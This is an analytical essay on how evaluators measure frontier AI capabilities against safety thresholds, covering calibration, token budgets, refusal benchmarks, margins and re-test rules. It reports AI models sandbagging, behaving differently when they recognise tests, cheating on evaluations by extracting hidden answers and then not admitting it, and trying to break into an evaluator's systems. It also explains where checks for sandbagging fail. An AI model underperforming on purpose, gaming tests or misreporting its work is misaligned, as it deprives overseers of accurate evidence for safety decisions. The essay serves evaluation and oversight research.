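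Suppose a bank contains many unsolved items. Half have a true difficulty of 4 and half of 8, but calibration assigns them all a difficulty of 5. A new model with an ability of 6 passes the easier half 88% of the time and the harder half 12% of the time, so it passes 50% overall, and the adaptive test estimates its ability at 5. With a cut score of 5.5, the evaluator would place a dangerous model below the threshold, and more items of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate look more precise. If all the unsolved items had a true difficulty of 4 instead, the same model would pass 88% of them and get an estimate of 7.

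The sequential test has the same weakness. It calculates how likely each answer is at two ability levels, one below the cut and one above it, and those likelihoods are guesses if no calibration model was near the cut. An item bank calibrated on weaker models can show that a new model is more capable than they are. To measure how much more capable, evaluators need to recalibrate the hardest items with results from the new model and similar ones.

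Li and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem. They calibrated the science benchmark ARC on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested ATLAS on 322 later ones. With the strictest stopping rule, the mean error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 units to 0.126. When they held out a whole model family with a different architecture, it rose only to 0.091. The result for later models is fairly encouraging, but many models on a public leaderboard are variants of older ones, so the later models may not have been much stronger than those used for calibration. The mean error also doesn't show whether the later models' abilities were overestimated or underestimated, which matters a great deal at a cut score.

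### The cost of calibrating agent tasks

Adaptive testing requires calibration before it saves anything. Balkır and colleagues estimate that their method breaks even after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset. An institute that tests ten models a year would need seven years to break even, and its test items would probably be too easy long before then.

Calibration is especially expensive for long agent tasks, in which a model may use a computer and other tools for hours. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* used up to 32 runs per item for each model. With 32 runs per task, calibrating 200 tasks on 30 models would take 192,000 runs and cost nearly $2 million at $10 per run.

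Cheaper, weaker models can't replace expensive ones here because they fail nearly every long task, so their results don't show which tasks are harder. Agent benchmarks therefore typically need strong proprietary models, according to the same study. Few of these exist at any time, and running the same models repeatedly doesn't add test takers.

Predicting an item's difficulty from its text can reduce the testing needed to calibrate it. Truong (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, trained a neural network to do this and combined it with a generator that writes new questions for the adaptive test. On 22 benchmarks and 183 models, this was more reliable and efficient than the usual practice. But the benchmarks tested ordinary language skills, and the network could learn from many solved items. The description of a ten-hour hacking task may not show which step a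 model will fail, and predictions for tasks that no model has completed would again be extrapolations.

For agent tasks, the stopping rule may be more useful than the choice of items. A bank of 200 tasks might have only 30 near the cut, which leaves little to choose from, but every run the evaluator can skip saves money. Running tasks one at a time is slower, though. An evaluator can run 30 ten-hour tasks in parallel and finish the same day, while a sequential test that needs 22 of them takes more than nine days. Running them in batches of five or six and checking the bounds after each batch would take about two days and keep most of the saving.

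## Scores that misstate what a model can do

Evaluators observe only a model's performance, which depends on its ability but also on the tools and time they give it and on whether it tries. The methods described so far assume that a model's answers are a fair sample of what it can do. Suppose a model with an ability of θ = 2.5 performs one unit below that on every item. Its results look exactly like those of a model at 1.5. With a cut score of 2, the sequential test described above would place it below the cut 95% of the time, and a longer test would make this wrong result more certain.

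Performance can differ from ability for several reasons, most of which make a model look less dangerous than it is.

| Cause | What happens | Likely error at a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Poor prompts, tools or budgets hold the model back | Missing a dangerous model |
| Sandbagging | The model performs below its ability selectively or on purpose | Missing a dangerous model |
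| Changed behaviour under test | The model recognises a test and refuses tasks it could do | Missing a dangerous model |
| Cheating that counts as success | The model gets credit for a solution the evaluator did not intend | False alarm |
| Cheating that counts as failure | The model gets no credit for a task it might have solved honestly | Missing a dangerous model |

### How much the budget matters

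Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through good prompts, suitable tools and enough computing power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, varied how many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) a model could use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that for frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. If a capability threshold were set at eight hours, the result would fall below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

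A token limit affects the longest tasks most. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. In IRT terms, a low limit raises the difficulty of long items and hardly affects short ones. A model's failures on the longest items may therefore reflect the token limit rather than the model's ability.

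Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Lowering the cut score by the gain measured on older models would therefore be too small a correction for the newest ones.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual defaults, and let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. If one correct submission is enough to pass, this scoring is a fair test of exploits, because an attacker can see whether an exploit works. It would overstate a model's help with a laboratory procedure in which every failed try takes weeks.

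A score that is still rising when the model reaches its token limit is only a lower bound on the model's ability. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual token limit. More tokens would not have raised those scores, though better prompts or tools might have.

### Why a safety score is not a capability score

Even a well-equipped model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that underperform on capability tests and models that appear safer or more cooperative than they are. Either behaviour can lead a developer to apply weaker safeguards than the model needs, because the capability score is too low or the safety score is too high.

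Some benchmarks mix the two kinds of score. WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge, gives a model that refuses to answer the same credit as one that doesn't know. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fitted an IRT model with several abilities to the results of 100 open models on 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. It found two main abilities, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. WMDP scores correlated at −0.89 with reasoning and not significantly with safety. A good WMDP score among these models, all from March 2025 or earlier, was therefore mostly a sign of weak reasoning.

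The largest study of this kind is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by two independent researchers and two from AISI. It collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 items across eight safety benchmarks. An answer passed if it met the benchmark's scoring criteria, which for a harmful request usually meant a refusal. The researchers fitted a separate IRT model to each benchmark, giving each AI model eight "abilities", and then looked for a smaller set of factors that could explain them. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

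The first factor is refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and models that did well on the other two tended to do badly on it (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The third, contextual harm, correlated with strictness at 0.65. Some of the statistical criteria favoured two factors rather than three, so the exact number is less certain than the finding that one is too few. This part of the analysis used only the 134 models with complete results.

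Averaging refusal and over-refusal benchmarks can hide large differences between models. Suppose model X refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 40% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 75% and answers 80%. Both average 77% across two refusal benchmarks and one over-refusal benchmark. If the evaluator adds a third refusal benchmark, X rises to 81% and Y slips to 76%, so X looks safer although neither model has changed.

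No combination of refusal and truthfulness scores shows whether a model is below a capability threshold. A model may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent even though it knows how, or it may agree and give useless instructions. Evaluators need to test capability on a version that doesn't refuse. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final version and a "railfree" version, which presumably had the usual safeguards removed.

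### Answers that do not fit the estimated ability

Neuropsychologists have long had to identify patients who feign memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. A score of 10 or lower would occur by chance only about once in 7,000 tests, so it suggests that the patient recognises the right answers and avoids them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this idea on small language models instructed to underperform. The models mostly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so below-chance scores were a poor way to detect deliberate underperformance.

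Person-fit statistics use more of the information in the answers. They look for odd patterns in one model's results across items, unlike differential item functioning, which is about a single item's results across groups of models. In this example, both models pass three of six items. Because every item has a = 1, both get an estimated ability of 0.

| Difficulty | Chance of a pass at θ = 0 | Model A | Model B |
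|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | Pass | Fail |
| −2 | 88% | Pass | Pass |
| −1 | 73% | Pass | Pass |
| 1 | 27% | Fail | Pass |
| 2 | 12% | Fail | Fail |
| 3 | 5% | Fail | Fail |

Model B failed the easiest item and passed a fairly hard one, a pattern about 55 times less likely than A's. The statistic adds up the log-probabilities of the answers,

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and then compares the total with what is normal at that ability:

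l_z = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l)

Here l is −0.98 for A and −4.98 for B. The expected value is −2.28 and the standard deviation is 1.43, so l_z is 0.9 for A and −1.9 for B. A strongly negative l_z means the answers are unlikely for any model at the estimated ability.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested whether the person-fit statistic l_z could detect models that had been told to change their behavior, using 196 HarmBench items. A system prompt told each model that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the run, the instruction applied to every item, only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. Runs with an l_z of −0.87 or lower were flagged. That cutoff also flagged 10% of the 171 models answering normally, so the false-alarm rate was 10%.

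Person fit flagged 90% of the runs that targeted one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those in which the model changed its behaviour on every item. There were about 30 runs of each type, so the 95% interval for the 90% figure is roughly 75% to 97%.

Even with these detection rates, most flags could be false. Suppose one model in 100 sandbags on a single category. Among 1,000 models, the test would flag about nine of the ten sandbaggers and 99 of the 990 others, so only one flag in 12 would be correct. The test may flag a model that isn't sandbagging because its skills are uneven or because it has seen the answers to some hard items. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model sandbagged.

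### Comparing a model with its own history

Person fit misses most uniform changes because a model that performs one unit lower on every item produces a normal pattern for a model of lower ability. To detect such a change, an evaluator needs an earlier estimate of the same model's ability.

The researchers re-estimated each model's ability with a 40-item test and flagged changes larger than the smallest gap such a test can reliably detect. The instruction to be cautious on every item moved the estimate by a median of 1.69 units, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the selective instructions. This check caught 84% of the runs with the uniform instruction. Together, the two checks caught 94–97% of runs of every type, but their false alarms also add up, so the combined false-alarm rate may exceed 10%.

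Comparing a model's score with its past scores works only if the past scores are accurate. A new model has none, and if a model has underperformed since its first test, its past scores are too low. A predecessor's scores are a weak substitute because developers expect a new model to differ in ability.

The experiment's instructions raised the models' refusal scores, so it tested whether evaluators can detect a model that looks safer than usual. It did not test the case that matters most for a capability threshold, which is a model that hides its skill at hacking. The models were also following a prompt, which the study's abstract calls "naive sandbagging". The researchers expect that models trained to vary their behaviour would be harder to catch.

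In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on certain tests. A second team had to identify which ones. It classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two when it could also train the models. But training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model.

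The same training also improved some honest models, so it can't reliably detect sandbagging. This limitation matters less for a threshold decision, because if training on one demonstration raises a model's score, anyone able to fine-tune the model could get the same improvement. The higher score is therefore the better estimate of the danger, whether or not the model was sandbagging. However, the result comes from very few models, and Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging a model develops by itself may be harder to remove.

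Evaluators can also look beyond a model's answers for signs that its scores are misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically. Reviewing written reasoning can miss what a model doesn't write down. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without saying so.

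### Cheating

Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. The model may find the solution, for instance on the internet, or satisfy the automatic grader without doing the intended task. In CAISI's past tests, successes obtained by cheating made up 0.1% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating, and these figures are lower bounds. Such successes make the score wrong, and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, adds that for measurement purposes it doesn't matter whether the model meant to break a rule.

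Evaluators can't reliably detect cheating by asking the model. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested attempted to cheat on some cyber tasks. The models did not consistently admit it when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their reasoning. AISI found no clear relation between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, so evaluators can't apply one standard correction to all scores.

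Tasks with no legitimate solution provide better evidence of cheating, because a model can pass them only by cheating. NIST cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, cheating made one of METR's main measurements unusable. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In some runs, the model extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored these runs.

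| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of at least 24. At one doubling every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress.

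Each way of scoring the runs in which a model cheats makes a different assumption about what it would have done otherwise. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with three honest passes, three honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. Its pass rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if METR discards them and 70% if they count as successes. Counting them as failures assumes that the model would have failed all four without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have passed all four. Discarding them assumes that it would have passed as often as in its honest runs, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Discarding cheating runs also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

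METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. From these it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below even the High threshold in that area. Both judgements seem reasonable, but METR's would have been more independent if it had rested on METR's own measurement. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

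### Which scoring suits a threshold about danger

How to score a cheating run should depend on whether the same shortcut would work outside the test. If the threshold is about automating AI research, finding the answer in hidden files should not count, since real research problems have no answer file. If the threshold is about helping novices with known biological threats, finding published instructions may be the help a novice needs. In the case CAISI saw most often, models crashed a server instead of exploiting the flaw the task was about. That would count towards a threshold for disrupting services but not towards one for taking control of them.

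Some cheating is evidence of a dangerous capability. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, leaving it with no solution. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed and had nothing to do with the assigned task, but a successful one would have been relevant to a cyber threshold. An evaluator who only marks such a run as a failure loses that evidence.

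When a model uses a shortcut that would not work outside the test, the run doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. METR's standard method gives no credit for such runs, which is sensible for a public chart because the model didn't do the work. For a safety threshold, however, this method can make a model look less capable simply because it cheats more. A developer should therefore count these runs as successes when trying to show that a model is below a threshold, and as failures when trying to show that it has reached one. Sol's point estimates under these two rules fall on opposite sides of a 40-hour threshold, so the test could not have settled whether Sol had reached it.

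When a model cheats on a task, evaluators can usually resolve the doubt about its ability by closing the loophole and running the task again. Without such reruns, the stricter rule would prevent them from ever clearing a model that cheats often, however weak it was. METR thinks that the prompt and the wording of the task also affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions may help. Older models then have to attempt the repaired version too, as they do when an item is reworded.

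## Ruling a capability out: ceilings, margins and re-test dates

Developers use most capability tests to show that a model is below a threshold, so that they can release it without stronger safeguards. The argument has three premises:

1. A model with the dangerous capability would pass most of these tasks.
2. The evaluator tested this model at full strength.
3. The model failed most of the tasks.

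If all three are true, the model lacks the capability. The tasks don't have to resemble the danger, as long as any dangerous model could do them, so the test can need fairly few resources. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used this argument for a threshold about automating all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Automating all of that work is hard to test directly, but an entry-level researcher can do many software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, so Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not do a wide range of those tasks.

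Passing the tasks doesn't prove that a model has the capability. A model that completes eight-hour software tasks may still be unable to choose a research question or notice that a result is wrong. Suppose a model with the capability would pass each of ten tasks 80% of the time. It would pass two or fewer in only about one in 13,000 runs of the test, so a score that low is strong evidence against the capability. It would pass nine or more in 38% of runs, but a good programmer with no research judgement might do so just as often, in which case a score that high isn't evidence either way.

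The second premise limits how certain the conclusion can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that poor tools or sandbagging would have made the model fail whatever its ability. If the evaluator starts with even odds that the model has the capability, a complete failure reduces the probability only to about 9%. Further failures under the same conditions barely reduce it, because poor tools or sandbagging could explain them too. The evaluator would learn more by checking the elicitation than by repeating the test.

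Version 2.2 set four conditions to address these weaknesses. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had covered the important routes to harm, and to check that failures came from the model and not from faults in the test. It had to test without safety training that could hide a capability, using the resources a realistic attacker would have. It also had to forecast how much results might improve before the next full round of tests. If Anthropic could not make this case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, so inconclusive evidence led to stronger safeguards.

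### What a near-perfect score leaves open

If a model passes 50 items on a 100-item test, where each item has discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0, its estimated ability is 0, with a standard error of 0.2. If it passes 98, the estimate is 3.9, with a standard error of about 0.7.

The larger standard error still understates the problem, because the uncertainty extends further above the estimate than below it. A result of 98 out of 100 is compatible with true pass rates from about 93% to 99.8%, which correspond to abilities from 2.6 to 6.0. With a cut score of 5, the evaluator could not rule the capability out. If the model passes all 100 items, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its ability is at least 3.5, but the test provides no upper limit.

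Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is across 60 text benchmarks. They compared the best score on each benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and divided the gap by its approximate standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE² = [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of items. The usual formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues used its square root so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate. The index is 1 when the top five models have identical scores and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. If the scores run from 90% to 95%, the index is 0.83 for a benchmark of 100 items and 0.16 for a benchmark of 10,000.

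Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. The exact count depends on the settings. When Akhtar and colleagues used the top three models instead of the top five, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but more than half moved to a different one of the five saturation classes.

A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference is not statistically significant by itself, but age still predicted saturation in a regression that included the other properties. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated, as the example of 100 and 10,000 items shows.

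Two supposed protections against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private test items were about as saturated as public ones, and benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. The format comparison had around 30 benchmarks on each side, but only four benchmarks were private, so the evidence on secrecy is weak. Even when secrecy prevents a leak, models can still get better at the task. Benchmarks written by experts, however, seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

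A safety evaluator should not use this index to decide when to retire a test. If the five best models all score 5%, the index is close to 1, but the test may still rule out the capability for all five. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than saturation, although their index doesn't distinguish the two. A test may also separate the best models well when all of them are already above the cut score. For a threshold, the decision should depend on whether the test still has enough items that a model just below the cut score would fail.

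### METR's ceiling

METR's time horizon tasks show how a good test can stop providing an upper limit on a model's capability. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended to 60 hours or more, so an evaluator could not rule out a time horizon of a working week.

Near the ceiling, a few tasks can decide the result. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizon without the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects how few long tasks there were. With a cut score of eight hours, the choice between two reasonable sets of tasks would have decided whether the model was above or below it.

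Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR considers the mix of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. METR issued its May 2026 warning about horizons above 16 hours when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

The next month, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities but could not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But METR found that it occasionally misread subtle instructions and that it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

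METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's observed weaknesses and partly on the model being roughly in line with past trends, which a small amount of information from Anthropic supported. The conclusion was reasonable, and METR said that a more confident one would need more time, tests and information. But an argument from trends is least reliable when capability jumps suddenly, and such jumps are one of the main things a safety test should catch.

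### Biology tests that settle nothing

Anthropic described a similar problem with biological weapons when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly and easily, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests mainly covered knowledge, so passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

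The company also supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do the practical work in a laboratory. The results were ambiguous too, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

A trial of a model that has since been surpassed can still be useful if it finds a danger. If novices with last year's model succeed much more often than novices without it, a more capable model with the same safeguards will probably help at least as much. But if last year's model makes no difference, the developer learns little about this year's. Slow trials are therefore better at showing that a model has crossed a threshold than at ruling this out, which is what developers mostly need them for.

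### Harder tasks, human trials, judgement and precaution

The obvious response to a ceiling is to write harder tasks, as METR did in November. This restores the original argument, but each extension takes more work than the last. Timing humans twice on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work, even if every attempt succeeded. Models will also catch up with the new tasks quickly. If a suite can measure horizons up to eight times as long as the best model's, and horizons double every 3.6 months, models will reach its limit in about 11 months.

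Human trials measure more directly how much a model helps people, but the people in them may already depend on AI. In METR's trial with software developers, some refused to take part or left out tasks because they expected AI to speed them up. The remaining tasks were those AI helped with least, so METR believes the data understated the benefit. Developers also began running several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

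METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems. METR asked all participants to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, and randomly assigned each of them to use Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. So participants could not leave out work that suited AI, and nobody had to work without AI. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

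The result compares two models on a single task. It doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, which is what a threshold with a fixed baseline requires. An evaluator could multiply the speed-ups from a series of such trials, each comparing a new model with its predecessor, but the errors would accumulate as they do in a chain of linked tests.

Expert judgement can use evidence that tests miss, but it is harder for outsiders to check. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Its evidence included a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not do the job. Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

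Judgements by outsiders are more independent, but readers may still be unable to check them. METR had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so someone with the same access might have reached a different conclusion. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they have to rely on its word.

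The last option is to adopt safeguards without proof that they are necessary. Anthropic did this for biological weapons and found them feasible at a reasonable cost. It also judged Opus 4.6 to be below the research threshold, but still wrote a report on the model's sabotage risk, similar to what its policy required for models above that threshold.

Precaution has two limits. First, Anthropic found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. Second, although a developer can refuse more biology questions as a precaution, other safeguards may not be available when it needs them. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, says that security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and will probably require government help.

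When safeguards are affordable, adopting them as a precaution seems better than waiting for a decisive test. Expensive tasks and trials make more sense when the safeguards would be very costly, such as halting a training run, because better evidence could change a much bigger decision.

### How large the margin should be

A developer that still relies on a test has to set the cut score below the threshold by a margin that covers measurement error, link error, any ability the evaluator failed to elicit, and progress before the next test.

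Suppose a threshold corresponds to a 50% time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The table gives an allowance for each part of the margin as a factor and as a number of doublings. The factor of two for measurement error is METR's rough figure for the effect of the task mix. The allowances for linking and elicitation are examples, and a model tested with a low token limit could need a far larger elicitation allowance.

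| Part of the margin | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 2 | 1.00 |
| Link error | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| Elicitation shortfall | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| Six months of growth | 3.2 | 1.67 |

The last row assumes that horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal gives for METR's November update. At that rate, horizons double 6/3.6 = 1.67 times in six months, which is growth by a factor of 2^1.67, or about 3.2.

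Multiplying all four factors would give a margin of 12, but measurement and link errors are unlikely both to be at their worst in the same direction. If they are independent, they combine as squares:

√(1.00² + 0.32²) = 1.05 doublings

The other two allowances are expected gains, so they add in full. The total is 1.05 + 0.58 + 1.67 = 3.30 doublings, a factor of about 10. Dividing the 160-hour threshold by this factor gives a cut score of about 16 hours. If the developer tests every three months instead, the allowance for growth falls to 0.83 doublings and the cut score can rise to 29 hours for the same threshold.

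The testing rules determine what the growth allowance has to cover. A released model's weights don't improve by themselves, so if the developer fully tests every new model, the allowance only has to cover better prompts, tools and fine-tuning for the old one. If the developer skips the full test for new models that seem only slightly better, or lets staff use new models internally before the test, the allowance also has to cover those models' gains. The example uses the full rate of progress, which assumes that new models may go untested for six months.

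Past growth may also be a poor guide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), relays an estimate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). If a developer had assumed a doubling every seven months, it would have allowed for 1.8-fold growth in six months. At twice that pace, horizons would grow 3.3-fold, and at three times the pace 5.9-fold. The 3.6-month rate is more recent and may already include some of the acceleration, so a developer shouldn't simply double it.

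Anthropic's early experience shows how hard it is to justify a margin. Its first policy required a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

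### False alarms and misses

The right margin also depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model has reached the threshold. If the developer applies safeguards unnecessarily, it pays the cost of a false alarm, F. If it fails to apply them when they are necessary, the result is a miss, with a cost of M, the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. Applying them has the lower expected cost when

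p × M > (1 − p) × F

or equivalently when p > F/(F + M). If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should act at a probability of only 1%. If it is four times as costly, the developer should act at 20%.

The same test result can therefore justify one safeguard but not another. Extra monitoring may slightly inconvenience some users, while halting a training run may cause a company to lose its position in the market. If there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, the developer might reasonably add monitoring and continue training. Google DeepMind's "tracked" levels, which trigger assessment and mitigation before a risk becomes critical, follow a similar principle.

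A saturated test requires a wider safety margin, which leads to more false alarms. If errors are roughly normal and the evaluator has no other evidence, keeping p below 1% requires an estimate at least 2.33 standard errors below the threshold. That margin is about 0.5 units of ability when the model passes half of the 100 items, but about 1.6 units when it passes 98%. A developer can reduce false alarms without accepting more misses by paying for harder items.

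Nobody can estimate the harm from a biological attack precisely, so the ratio of M (the harm from a miss) to F (the harm from a false alarm) will always be partly a guess, but it is still useful to write down. A developer that refuses to act at a probability of 5% is treating a miss as less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and outsiders may disagree with that.

### When to test again

Anthropic has tried several kinds of re-test rule.

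| Policy | When Anthropic assesses models |
|---|---|
| First version (2023) | Every three months |
| Version 2.2 (2025) | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation |
| Version 3.4 (2026) | A risk report every three to six months, with separate analyses for models that are much more capable or pose much greater risks |

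Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. If a new algorithm makes a model as good as one trained with four times the computing power, effective compute has risen fourfold.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six, after finishing a round of tests three days late. It said the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. The change improves the evidence for the second premise, but each result has to remain valid for twice as long. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the growth allowance rises from a factor of 1.8 to 3.2.

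Unlike a fixed interval, a trigger based on compute adapts to the pace of progress. In the policy's example of a normal year, effective compute rises ninefold, so a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, it would take less than four months. But a compute trigger can miss gains from better tools or prompts, which is why version 2.2 also had a time limit.

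Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) depends more on the company's judgement. Between regular reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The rule for internal models matters because a model can speed up AI research without being released.

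Both triggers require Anthropic to notice the increase first. If its tests have saturated, a much better model may score only slightly higher than its predecessor. Re-testing only after a clear gain would then miss the improvement, so the regular reports are an important backstop.

A developer could also calculate the re-test date from the model's score. In the 160-hour example, measurement error, link error and elicitation together require a margin of 1.64 doublings, or a factor of 3.1. Without any allowance for growth, the cut score would be about 51 hours. The time until the next test is then

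3.6 months × log₂(51 / measured horizon)

For a model with a 10-hour horizon, this gives about eight and a half months. For one with a 40-hour horizon, roughly the working week that Faisal reports for recent models, it gives less than six weeks. METR says a time horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so the next round would have to start about a month after the last one ended.

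This rule gives stronger models shorter re-test intervals, but it needs a good forecast of growth and a test that can reliably measure 40 hours. A developer should therefore also set a maximum interval, and re-test early if new tools or an unexpected result make the forecast doubtful.

### Who may change a cut score

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They can propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences in a change log.

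Because the policy contains no numerical cut scores, Anthropic can change how it interprets a test without amending the policy. The risk reports may explain such a change, but as GovAI points out, they rely largely on self-reporting. The policy requires outside review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and contains redactions that stop readers from assessing its conclusions, though the trust can request a review in other cases. Anthropic's staff could therefore decide that a model is below that threshold, partly by reinterpreting a test, and so avoid the mandatory review.

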